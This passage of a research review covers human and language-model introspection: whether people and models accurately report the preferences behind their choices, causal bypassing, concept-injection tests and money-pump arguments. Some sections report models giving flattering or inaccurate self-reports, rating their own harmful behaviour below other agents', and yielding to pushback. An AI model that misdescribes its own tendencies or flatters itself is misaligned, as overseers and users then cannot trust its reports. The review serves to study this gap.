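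A person can give an accurate report without any special knowledge of her own mind. She might remember that she kept choosing large homes and conclude that she cares about size, or assume that she cares about whatever most people care about. To test for this, the researchers recruited 600 observers, of whom 421 remained after exclusions, and paired each with someone from the first home study or the film study. The observer saw all of that person's choices, guessed the weights behind them and earned a bonus for accuracy. The people who had made the choices got no such bonus, yet their reports accounted for more of the variation in the fitted weights than the observers' guesses did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films.

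People therefore know something about their choices that an observer of the same choices does not. This knowledge might come from memory rather than introspection. Someone in Manhattan who has always given up space for a good location, for example, can remember doing so, while her observer has no such memory. But if memories like this explained the result, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have given better reports, and they did not. Observers who resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background were no better at guessing either. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most plausible explanation but do not claim to have proved it.

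People were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. The researchers asked about three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that counts at all, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. People could use these shortcuts in six possible ways, including not at all, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Between a third and a half of people correctly reported their method, almost exactly as the experts had predicted.

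The method may be hard to report partly because it often makes no difference to the choice. If the flat-hunter looked only at the commute, which matters most to her, she would choose B. If she gave size and commute equal weight, B would win by 13 to 12. If she only noted which flat was better on each attribute, B would get her weight of 0.7 for the commute and A would get her weight of 0.3 for size. All three shortcuts lead to the flat she would pick by careful calculation, so she could be wrong about which method she uses without choosing a worse flat.

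Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave participants tests of attention and reasoning and questionnaires about self-insight, but none of these measures predicted who would do well. People who feel they know themselves well apparently don't know themselves better than others do, at least for choices like these.

An important limitation of the study is that it can miss mistaken self-models. The flat-hunter would score very well because she would choose homes by her spreadsheet, and the weights she reported would match those the researchers inferred from her choices. Her mistake is that the rest of her life shows different weights, which the experiment doesn't measure. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may weigh attributes in a table differently from how they would in real life. Their results show that people can describe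 how they made a long series of deliberate choices, but not whether those choices reflect what they want from a home.

### Planting preferences in a language model

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two language models OpenAI released in 2024. Adam Morris worked on both studies. The researchers could set the weights behind a model's choices themselves instead of having to discover them.

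The researchers made up 100 decision-makers, each facing one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo, and Thor for a refrigerator. The options differed in five attributes, and each decision-maker got a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for floor area, 30 for ceiling height and 0 for everything else, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. A large condo with a floor area of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.5 is worth −80 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5 = −57 to him. A small condo with a floor area of 0.2 and a ceiling height of 0.6 is worth −80 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.6 = 2, so he takes the small one.

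The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a narrow set of examples made up of 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. Each example included the options and the choice but not the weights. Afterwards the models made new choices for Macbeth and the others, and the weights fitted to those choices correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The models had acquired new preferences, in the thin sense of dispositions to choose, but they acted on them only when playing a part.

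In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The experiment needs random weights because models with ordinary preferences about condos could report many of them correctly just by knowing that people usually like space and high ceilings. That knowledge would not help predict the preferences of a Macbeth who is as likely to want a small condo as a large one. As a check, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, without the fine-tuning, and the answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models had not learned the planted weights perfectly, so some common sense may have survived in their choices and made the right answers easier to guess. If this had mattered much,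 the original models would have guessed better. And because each report came from a fresh conversation, the models could not infer the weights by looking back at their choices, as the human observers did.

The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters for whom nobody had planted preferences, where the models had to use their own ideas about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. But without randomly assigned weights, common sense shapes what the models choose for these characters, so it can also help the models describe those choices.

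Plunkett and colleagues note that their trained models come close to the correlation of about 0.80 in people. But the two figures are not a sound basis for ranking people and models, because they were calculated differently and came from different tasks. The human figure is an average of correlations calculated separately for each person, while the models' figure pools all the attributes of all the decision-makers. When Morris and colleagues pooled their data, the standardised slope, which is closer to the models' measure, was 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for films. People had also just made 100 choices of one kind and could remember them, whereas the models had to report 100 different sets of weights with no memory of having used them.

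### Reading a preference or reciting a description

Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models were introspecting. Fine-tuning made the models choose small condos for Macbeth, but it may also have made them likely to describe Macbeth as someone who wants a small condo, without the description depending on the disposition to choose. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, named this possibility causal bypassing. It occurs when whatever changes an internal state also causes an accurate report of that state, without the state itself contributing to the report.

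A person can know herself in a similar way. Suppose she believes she hates crowds because her mother has always told her so. If she does hate them, she will answer correctly when asked, but she would give the same answer if her tastes had changed. This kind of self-model stops being accurate when her preferences change, and she will then make plans based on preferences she no longer has.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already given models something like the observer test. They trained Llama 70B, a model from Meta, to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. Then they trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted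 its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving the observing model more examples hardly helped.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o again to change its behaviour, using data that contained no questions about what it would do. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the predictions had come from a description stored during the first round, they should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

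This is good evidence of privileged access, meaning information about a model that is available to the model itself but not to an outsider with the same data. But the access is quite limited. A model could predict the second character of its reply by starting to compute the reply internally and reading off the character, without knowing why it answers as it does. The models also lost their advantage on harder questions. For example, they could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, and GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5% to 74.5%).

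A model might also predict itself better than other models can simply because it resembles itself more than it resembles them. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this by testing 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They measured which of two sentences each model treated as more probable, then asked the model which was better English. If models could consult their own probabilities, their answers should have matched those probabilities better than they matched a nearly identical model's, but they did not. These models had no training in self-prediction, which may be why the result differs from Binder and colleagues'.

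Models also seem to infer their own settings from their writing, as an outsider would. A language model's temperature controls how randomly it picks its words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a "crazy" sentence and then judge their own temperature. The models nearly always answered that it was high, whatever it really was. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than each other's.

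The most direct way to rule out causal bypassing is to change a model's internal state without training it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the activity of Anthropic's Claude models while asking whether they noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before they had written anything from which they could have worked it out. Morris and Plunkett considered this the only experiment that effectively excluded bypassing. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

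Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check*, doubt that even this amounts to introspection. They repeated the experiment on openly available models and added trials with no injection, in which the prompt said that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often classed these trials as injections too. They still could not tell the two apart when the researchers offered "the prompt did it" as a separate answer. The models may only have detected that something was odd. This offers a simpler explanation for Lindsey's result but does not refute it, because Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models.

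Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard than privileged access. For introspection in the strong sense, they require a representation *about* another internal state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its internal activity passed some threshold would be reliable, but it would not meet this standard because it would not represent anything about itself. Singh and colleagues find no convincing evidence of such a representation in language models. They accept that the experiment with planted weights had strong controls against guessing, but note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge.

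This standard seems too strict for judging whether an agent plans from a wrong picture of itself. A self-model is useful if it is accurate and changes when the agent's preferences change, even if the mechanism behind it is as simple as a thermostat. It matters more whether the agent's reports depend on the same thing as its choices.

### One preference behind both the choice and the report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for that dependence inside the Qwen3 models, whose internal workings are open to inspection. They planted random preferences as before and tested the models repeatedly during training. Early on, the choices of the largest, 32-billion-parameter model already correlated with the planted weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and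 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything.

For part of its training, the model, like the flat-hunter, had settled preferences but described them poorly. Its self-model later caught up with its preferences. In a single test run, the gap mostly disappeared when the model could write out its reasoning before answering. Smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to describe their choices. Two of them ended up giving reports that were somewhat opposite to their actual choices, and the researchers don't know why.

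A language model processes text through a series of layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the training's effects layer by layer, they found that the preferences sat five or six layers earlier in the model that reported them well than in the one that reported them poorly. They suspect that a preference has to be in place early enough for the mechanism that puts things into words to use it. To test this, they confined the training to the early layers of a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report its preferences, and its reports improved markedly.

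They then built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one good and one poor reporter in each pair, and measured which parts of the trained network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The match between the two averaged 0.34 in the good reporters and 0.08 in the poor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Recovering the same share of the behaviour took 8 to 12 times fewer parts in the good reporters than in the poor ones.

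This result makes causal bypassing a less likely explanation for accurate reports, at least in these models. If a separate description of Macbeth produced the reports, there would be little reason for them to rely on the same parts of the network as the choices. The result also softens the contrast between privileged access and a stored fact, because the model seems to store the preference itself and use it for both the choice and the report. But the result holds for groups of models and not for every model. Some models reported accurately with little overlap between the parts used for choices and for reports, and Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models may have reached the right answer in an unrelated way.

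### Tendencies without a list of attributes

In all the experiments with planted weights, the researchers named five attributes and asked for five numbers. Users of language models more often want to know something vaguer, such as whether a model will give in to pressure or lie. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared what twelve model versions predicted about themselves with how they behaved on nine sets of tests. The versions included recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

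When a model had only a description of the situations, its predictions barely correlated with its behaviour (0.04). Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, answered that it would abandon a correct answer under pushback 0% of the time, whatever the subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the answers correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves correlated with it at 0.35.

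The recent, more powerful models were no better at this than the smaller ones. Models also estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below their estimate for AI agents in general. These findings resemble Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The models apply a general theory of how such agents behave, and they give a more flattering answer when asked about themselves.

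Part of the explanation could be that there was little for a model to know about itself. On tests of factual knowledge, nearly all models find the same subjects hard, so a general theory of which subjects are hard works as well as self-knowledge. But the models also did poorly on tests where they differed a lot from one another. Some of those tests involve long interactions, which are hard for anyone to predict from the opening alone.

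Training doesn't clearly solve the problem. In an experiment in *Strangers to Themselves*, fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes two small models trained to judge claims about how their answers would change with the prompt. Both improved a great deal, but each model was no better at predicting itself than the other model was at predicting it after training on the same data.

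The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Models have done well at predicting a short answer, which they can partly compute as they make the prediction, and at reporting weights that consistently govern a narrow kind of choice. They have done badly when a tendency emerges over a long answer or depends on many details of the situation. Size and training also matter, since the smaller Qwen3 models failed at a task that the largest one mastered.

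### Relying on a self-model

Nobody in these experiments lost anything by giving a wrong report, because the reports came after the choices or had no effect on them. The flat-hunter lost out because she acted on hers, but the human results suggest that her error was unusually large. Her true weights, scaled so that the larger is 1, are 1 for the commute and 0.43 for size. In the home studies, people's reports were off by an average of 0.12 or 0.13 per attribute. If she underrated the commute and overrated size by 0.13 each, her weights would be 0.87 and 0.56, and B would still beat A by 9.76 to 7.65.

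She could choose wrongly if the flats were closer in value. Suppose Flat C scores 9 for size and 6 for commute. By her true weights of 0.3 and 0.7, C is worth 6.9 and B is worth 7.1. By the slightly mistaken weights, C wins by 10.26 to 9.76, so she takes C and loses 0.2. Errors this small mostly change the decision when the options are nearly equal, and then the loss is small. A typical person could give the weights she thinks she uses to an estate agent or a search program and get a sensible shortlist.

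The danger is greater for the minority whose reports are badly wrong, and they can't identify themselves by how insightful they feel. A simple check is to choose between twenty or thirty pairs of flats and see whether the reported weights predict the choices. Real decisions are a better test than choices from a table, since the flat-hunter would pass a test based on tables, but her record of paying for fast trains and refusing distant invitations would show that her report is wrong.

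This evidence does not show that the reasons people give for a single choice are accurate. The shoppers who chose stockings by position could not have listed position among nine attributes, because they did not know it affected their choice. Reports are most trustworthy when someone has already listed the features that might matter and the person reporting has paid attention to them repeatedly.

Language models' descriptions of themselves need the same check before anyone relies on them, and passing it for one kind of choice does little to guarantee passing it for another. GPT-4o could describe Macbeth's preferences among condos moderately well after thousands of examples of choices made with consistent weights. In a medical decision, the costs a model reports may differ from those its choices imply.

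## Language models whose stated priorities do not match their decisions

A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill can diagnose the disease and risk a false alarm, rule it out and risk missing a case, or order more tests before deciding. Her choice depends on how likely she thinks the disease is and how bad she considers each mistake. If she says that missing a case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but sends home patients who have a 30% chance of being ill, her stated preference differs from the preference her decisions reveal.

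In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in four language models from 2025: GPT-5 at its highest and lowest reasoning settings (GPT-5 High and GPT-5 Minimal), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models read short descriptions of patients and judged whether the patients had structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or, for crying infants, colic.

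### Working out costs from decisions

The researchers first gave a model a description of a patient and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. Separately, they gave it the same description and asked whether it could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model said it could not make a decision, they counted that as a deferral.

They then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral, and the model puts the probability of disease at 30%. Diagnosing the disease has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, because there is a 70% chance of a false alarm. Ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Deferring has a penalty of 0.5 whether or not the patient is ill, so it is the best option. With these penalties, a model should rule the disease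 out at probabilities below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. A researcher who sees a model switch at those two points can infer the penalties.

Real models don't switch so cleanly. Yamin and colleagues therefore assumed that a model picks each option with probability proportional to e^(−expected cost), so the option with the lowest expected cost is the most likely choice but not a certain one. For the patient above, this gives a 43% chance of deferring, 35% of diagnosing the disease and 21% of ruling it out. If every cost were ten times as large, the chance of deferring would be 88%. The overall size of the fitted costs therefore reflects how reliably the model picks the option with the lowest expected cost, and only their ratios describe its priorities.

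Finally, the researchers asked each model to give its own figures for the three costs. They calculated how often its decisions minimized cost under the fitted figures and under the self-reported ones.

| | Decisions explained by fitted costs | Decisions explained by self-reported costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.2% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% |
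| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% |

GPT-5 Minimal's self-reported priorities did worse than chance, since picking one of the three options at random would match a third of the decisions on average. The models' reports tended to overstate how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Asking about a particular patient instead of the disease in general did not reliably help. It raised Llama's match rate to 60.4% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 32.4%.

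The fitted costs have a head start, because the researchers chose them to explain these very decisions. With only three numbers to adjust, this can hardly account for GPT-5 Minimal's gap of 58 points, but it might account for much of Llama's gap of 6.5. In 3 of the 16 combinations of model and condition, the self-reported costs even did better than the fitted ones. (This can happen because the fitting method looks for the costs that make the whole set of decisions most probable, which need not give the most exact matches.)

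Fitted costs can also score high easily. Some models deferred almost every time in some settings, and any set of costs that gives deferral a low enough cost will match those decisions. The scores are better evidence that the models' reports were wrong than that the models were weighing costs carefully.

### Showing the model a probability

The fitted costs left between 18% and 39% of decisions unexplained. The models may have been inconsistent, or three numbers may be too few to describe their priorities. A model might, for example, consider a missed heart condition worse in a young patient than in an old one.

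Another experiment counts against that second explanation, at least for GPT-5 High. Yamin and colleagues added each model's own earlier probability estimate to the description and asked it to decide again. Fitted costs now explained all of GPT-5 High's decisions and between 85.0% and 94.5% of the other models'. If GPT-5 High had been applying different costs to young and old patients, it should have done so here too.

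But the models deferred less when they saw a probability, which implies a higher cost of deferral than before. Suppose a model at first defers whenever its estimate is between 2.5% and 90%, which fits costs of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.1 for a deferral. When it sees the estimate, it defers only between 12.5% and 50%, which fits a deferral cost of 0.5 with the other two costs unchanged. Its implied cost of deferral has risen fivefold, although nobody has told it anything about costs.

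The calculation assumes that a model uses its probability estimate when it decides. Without a number in the prompt, it may instead respond to something vaguer, such as how conclusive the symptoms sound, and the fitted costs will reflect that difference. The wording could also contribute. A model asked whether it *can* decide might answer no because it has no figure to go on, rather than because it assigns a low cost to more tests. Random error in the estimates is a less likely cause. When the researchers added noise that shifted the estimates by about 10% on average, the cost ratios from the original prompt changed by at most 2.5%.

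A more charitable explanation is that the models had good reason to defer less. The prompt presented the probability only as someone's estimate, so a model had no way to identify it as its own. A doctor who gets a second opinion may reasonably order fewer tests, since tests are most useful when her own estimate is uncertain. The fitted formula can't represent this because it gives deferral a fixed cost. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the added probability changed the preferences governing the models' choices, but if the formula was too simple, the fitted costs would have changed even if the preferences had not.

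Either way, the fitted costs describe a model together with a prompt, so it is misleading to speak of *the* costs a model assigns to its mistakes. The fitted costs can still be useful to a hospital that always uses the same prompt, but a single self-report cannot accurately describe two different sets of costs. Outside medicine, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that preferences estimated from models' one-off decisions did not carry over to strategic games.

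### What the models were asked

Another problem with the self-reports is that Yamin and colleagues asked the models to help design a diagnostic system and suggest what the relative costs of the errors "should be", not which costs the models were using. A doctor can know that she orders fewer tests than she believes she should. Her answer to a question about ideal costs would not match her decisions, but she would not be wrong about herself.

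In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and the models named the attribute that had mattered most to their choice. The researchers estimated the weight of each attribute from the same model's choices on other problems. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the models named the most influential attribute, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time.

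That second figure probably understates how well the models knew their reasons. When the weights predicted the wrong choice, Freedman and Toni compared the model's answer with the main reason for choosing the option it had rejected, so a match was unlikely. Among the choices that the weights predicted correctly, the rate could be as high as 0.610 / 0.804, or 76%. The models also rarely named an irrelevant attribute. When a drug's attributes included the thickness of the border on its label, they named it 0.2% of the time. But even at 76%, they would misidentify their main reason about a quarter of the time, with only four attributes to choose from.

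Models also misdescribe their own behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about how they typically handle everyday tasks, such as what they do when they cannot meet all of a user's requirements. The models' answers only partly matched what they did.

### Letting models answer "it depends"

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), one of the earlier attempts to measure the gap, compared models' general principles with their choices in particular situations. For example, it asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then whether "she" or "he" was the right pronoun for a nurse who had just walked into a room. Small changes in the situation often changed which principle the models followed. But some of the general questions were not about the model's own preferences, such as whether people care more about looks than money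 in a partner.

Gu and colleagues also made the models choose between two answers every time. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much forcing a choice matters. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, two at a time, and turned the answers into a stated ranking. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values, worked out a revealed ranking from the choices, and correlated the two rankings.

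When the models had to choose in both parts, the correlations varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing values, and left those answers out of the stated ranking. Every model gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the comparisons, and the correlations rose markedly across the models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. A model forced to choose between creativity and adaptability will choose one even if it has no real preference, and that arbitrary answer counts as much as a firm preference for truthfulness. Much of the original mismatch therefore seems to have come from forcing models to state preferences they did not have.

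When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlations fell to around zero or below. Many models declined so often that few decisions were left to rank, and some Mistral models were neutral about nearly every dilemma. The low correlations therefore don't show that these models act against their values.

Forcing a choice is more realistic in the dilemmas than in the comparisons of values. An assistant that finds evidence of fraud has to either report it or not, but it rarely needs to rank privacy above justice in general. A model that answers "depends" may have no overall ranking of the two values, in which case it has described itself correctly.

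### When a wrong report harms the agent

A hospital that chose GPT-5 Minimal because of its stated costs would get a very different diagnostician from the one it expected. This mismatch is bad for the hospital and its patients, but it doesn't show that the model acted against its own interests. The flat-hunter lost out only because she put her mistaken weights into her spreadsheet.

A wrong report is therefore evidence of a harmful self-model only if the agent relies on the same mistaken belief about itself when it acts, or if someone else acts on the report on its behalf. The result must also be worse by the agent's own preferences. Yamin and colleagues did not test this, because they asked for the costs separately from the decisions.

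Language models' descriptions of themselves sometimes have little to do with their behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, altered the internal activity of four small models while they answered questionnaires or played two gambling games. In one game, the player earns more with each pump of a balloon but loses out if it bursts. Changes based on descriptions of risk-taking people made the models describe themselves as bolder in 31 of 40 tests, but did not clearly affect their play in any of 40 tests. Changes based on the models' own choices in a game affected their play in all 16 tests but barely affected their self-descriptions. Combining the two kinds of change could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

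These models' questionnaire answers clearly did not determine how they played. By contrast, the models with trained-in weights that reported accurately used many of the same parts of the network for choosing and for reporting. The difference may arise because the models with trained-in weights had learned precise preferences about particular products, while "risk-taking" covers many behaviours that a model may handle separately.

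### Plans and instructions to copies

A self-description may have more influence when it is still in the model's context as the model acts. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task and then gave them the task. When both happened in one conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at about 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), which is similar to the figure for people.

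In separate conversations, the connection between stated intentions and behavior disappeared for nine of the eleven models. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models stated fairly similar intentions in both versions but behaved differently when those intentions weren't in the same conversation. This suggests that the earlier text influenced their behavior, but not necessarily that their own answers did. The questionnaires also described particular policies, and the researchers found that models tend to adopt a policy after being asked to evaluate it.

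An agent's written plans could have a similar effect. Suppose an agent that usually favours careful work writes "my priority is speed" in its notes and rereads the line before each step. It may then rush, so that its behaviour matches its description of itself. Like the flat-hunter, it would pass a test that compared its reports only with the choices it made while following them. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to observe how the agent works without the notes. The questionnaires are only indirect evidence for this, since the models did not write their answers as plans to follow.

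A model might also pass a mistaken self-description to a copy of itself. Mahajan and colleagues came close to testing this when they gave each model its own stated ranking of values as a standing instruction before the dilemmas. The instruction did not reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking. It often moved them further away, and did so consistently for Anthropic's Claude models. The ranking had sixteen values, which may be too many to apply at once. In earlier work that Mahajan and colleagues cite, similar instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six.

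Numerical instructions seem to work somewhat better. When Yamin and colleagues told models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, though often too far or not far enough. GPT-5 High was the model most likely to come close to the specified costs, but its fitted costs still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.

An obedient copy could therefore do worse than one without instructions. Suppose a model's decisions fit penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral, but it tells its copy that the penalty for a missed case is 20. For a patient with an 8% chance of disease, the original would rule the disease out, with an expected penalty of 0.08 × 4 = 0.32. The copy would calculate an expected penalty of 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 for ruling it out, and would defer instead. By the original's penalties, deferring is worse by 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18.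 Without the instruction, the copy would have made the same decision as the original. Neither group of researchers had models write penalties for their copies, so it is unclear how often this would happen in practice.

An experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that people struggle with this kind of delegation. People guided one AI agent with written instructions and another with examples of their choices, then picked one of the two to decide for them. They did not pick the better agent significantly more often than chance. Many didn't realise that the other agent matched their preferences better.

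### Developers who act on models' wishes

A mistaken self-report can also affect a model if its developer acts on the report. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to interview its models when it retires them and to record their preferences, but not to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had grown attached to a model. Anthropic developed the procedure and published a support page.

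The company went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model said it would like to keep exploring topics it cared about and share its "musings, insights, or creative works". Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company began publishing the model's weekly essays.

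Here Anthropic did act on a stated wish, so the model's description of its preferences could affect what it got. But nobody has shown whether that description was accurate. Anthropic acknowledges that the setting, and the model's trust in the company, can bias what a model says in an interview. The company could learn more by repeatedly offering a model a choice between writing essays and doing something else, in different settings, and having it do what it chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a similar method for choices between tasks. An unwanted newsletter would be a small loss, so it was reasonable to act on the interview without such a test.

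Larger requests warrant caution. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if someone had trained it to answer them. In *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* (2026), he adds that such answers depend heavily on the circumstances of the conversation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has accused Anthropic of, in effect, "training Claude that it may be conscious", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*.

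A model's answer about its priorities can be true even though it comes from training, since its choices come from training too. But training may shape the answers and the choices separately. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves barely tracked how human raters saw their behaviour. It suggests that training may teach models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave that way.

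It is also unclear how much a model's preferences affect its behavior outside the questions that reveal them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The rankings they fitted to these choices predicted 94.4% of the models' other choices on average. They then asked the models for essays, translations and other texts, and told them that if their text won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who did not know which outcome each text would fund preferred the text written for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.

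The models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman told them how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the resulting texts 76.8% of the time. The prospect of an outcome the models had chosen over others did not have that effect.

Other evidence suggests that some preferences have wider influence. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment in which how long models persisted with a task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful. They cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Before treating a model's stated wish as a mistake about its interests, a researcher would need to find a preference that affects what the model does even when nobody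 asks it to choose.

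## Preferring in circles: the money pump and preference reversals

An agent can describe its own preferences perfectly and still lose money by acting on them. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S. who can become a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate professor because the prestige is worth more to him than the extra $500, and he prefers associate to assistant professor for the same reason. But he prefers assistant to full professor because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

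Mr. S. has a sensible reason for each of these rankings and can report all three correctly. But whichever job he takes, he would rather have one of the others. In the story, a cynical department head notices this and charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor, then another $25 to become a full professor. As Mr. S. leaves satisfied, the head offers to make him an assistant professor again for another payment. Davidson and colleagues credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

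Mr. S. prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate professorship (B), B to the assistant professorship (C), and C to A. Suppose he holds A and will pay a trader 1 unit of money for any job he prefers to the one he has. He pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. He now has the job he started with and is 3 units poorer, and the trader can begin again. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), traces the term "money pump" to 1965. He doubts that Davidson and colleagues meant to show someone paying for what he could have kept. They may only have wanted to show that Mr. S. would regret any choice.

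Mr. S. holds all three of his rankings at once, whereas the woman who kept swapping her flat reservation ranked the flats differently on Sundays and Mondays. Davidson and colleagues say they would reconsider their verdict that Mr. S. is irrational if he had changed his mind about A and C halfway through the trades.

### Seeing the trades coming

If Mr. S. knows about all three offers in advance, he can work backwards from the last one. Once he holds B, he will pay for A, so accepting B at the second offer would leave him with A after paying 3 in total. If he refuses, he keeps C and has paid only 1. He prefers C to A, so he will refuse. Knowing this, he accepts the first offer and ends up with a job he prefers to the one he started with, at a price he was willing to pay.

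The trader can overcome this by repeating refused offers, as Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in *Money pump with foresight* (2000). In a version that Gustafsson works through, the trader makes three offers and repeats any that Mr. S. refuses. If Mr. S. refuses B at the second offer, he will get the same offer again and take it, because it is the last one. So at the second offer he is choosing between ending with B and ending with A after one more payment, and he prefers A. Refusing the first offer doesn't help, since the two remaining offers would also take him to B. He therefore accepts all three offers and pays 3 to end with the job he already had.

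A weakness of this pump is that Mr. S. has to trust himself to choose rationally later even if he has just chosen irrationally. If he suspects that one mistake would lead to others, he may reach a different conclusion. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) tried to improve on the earlier pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, and Gustafsson's book includes a pump that avoids the problem by having the exploiter ask for the money first.

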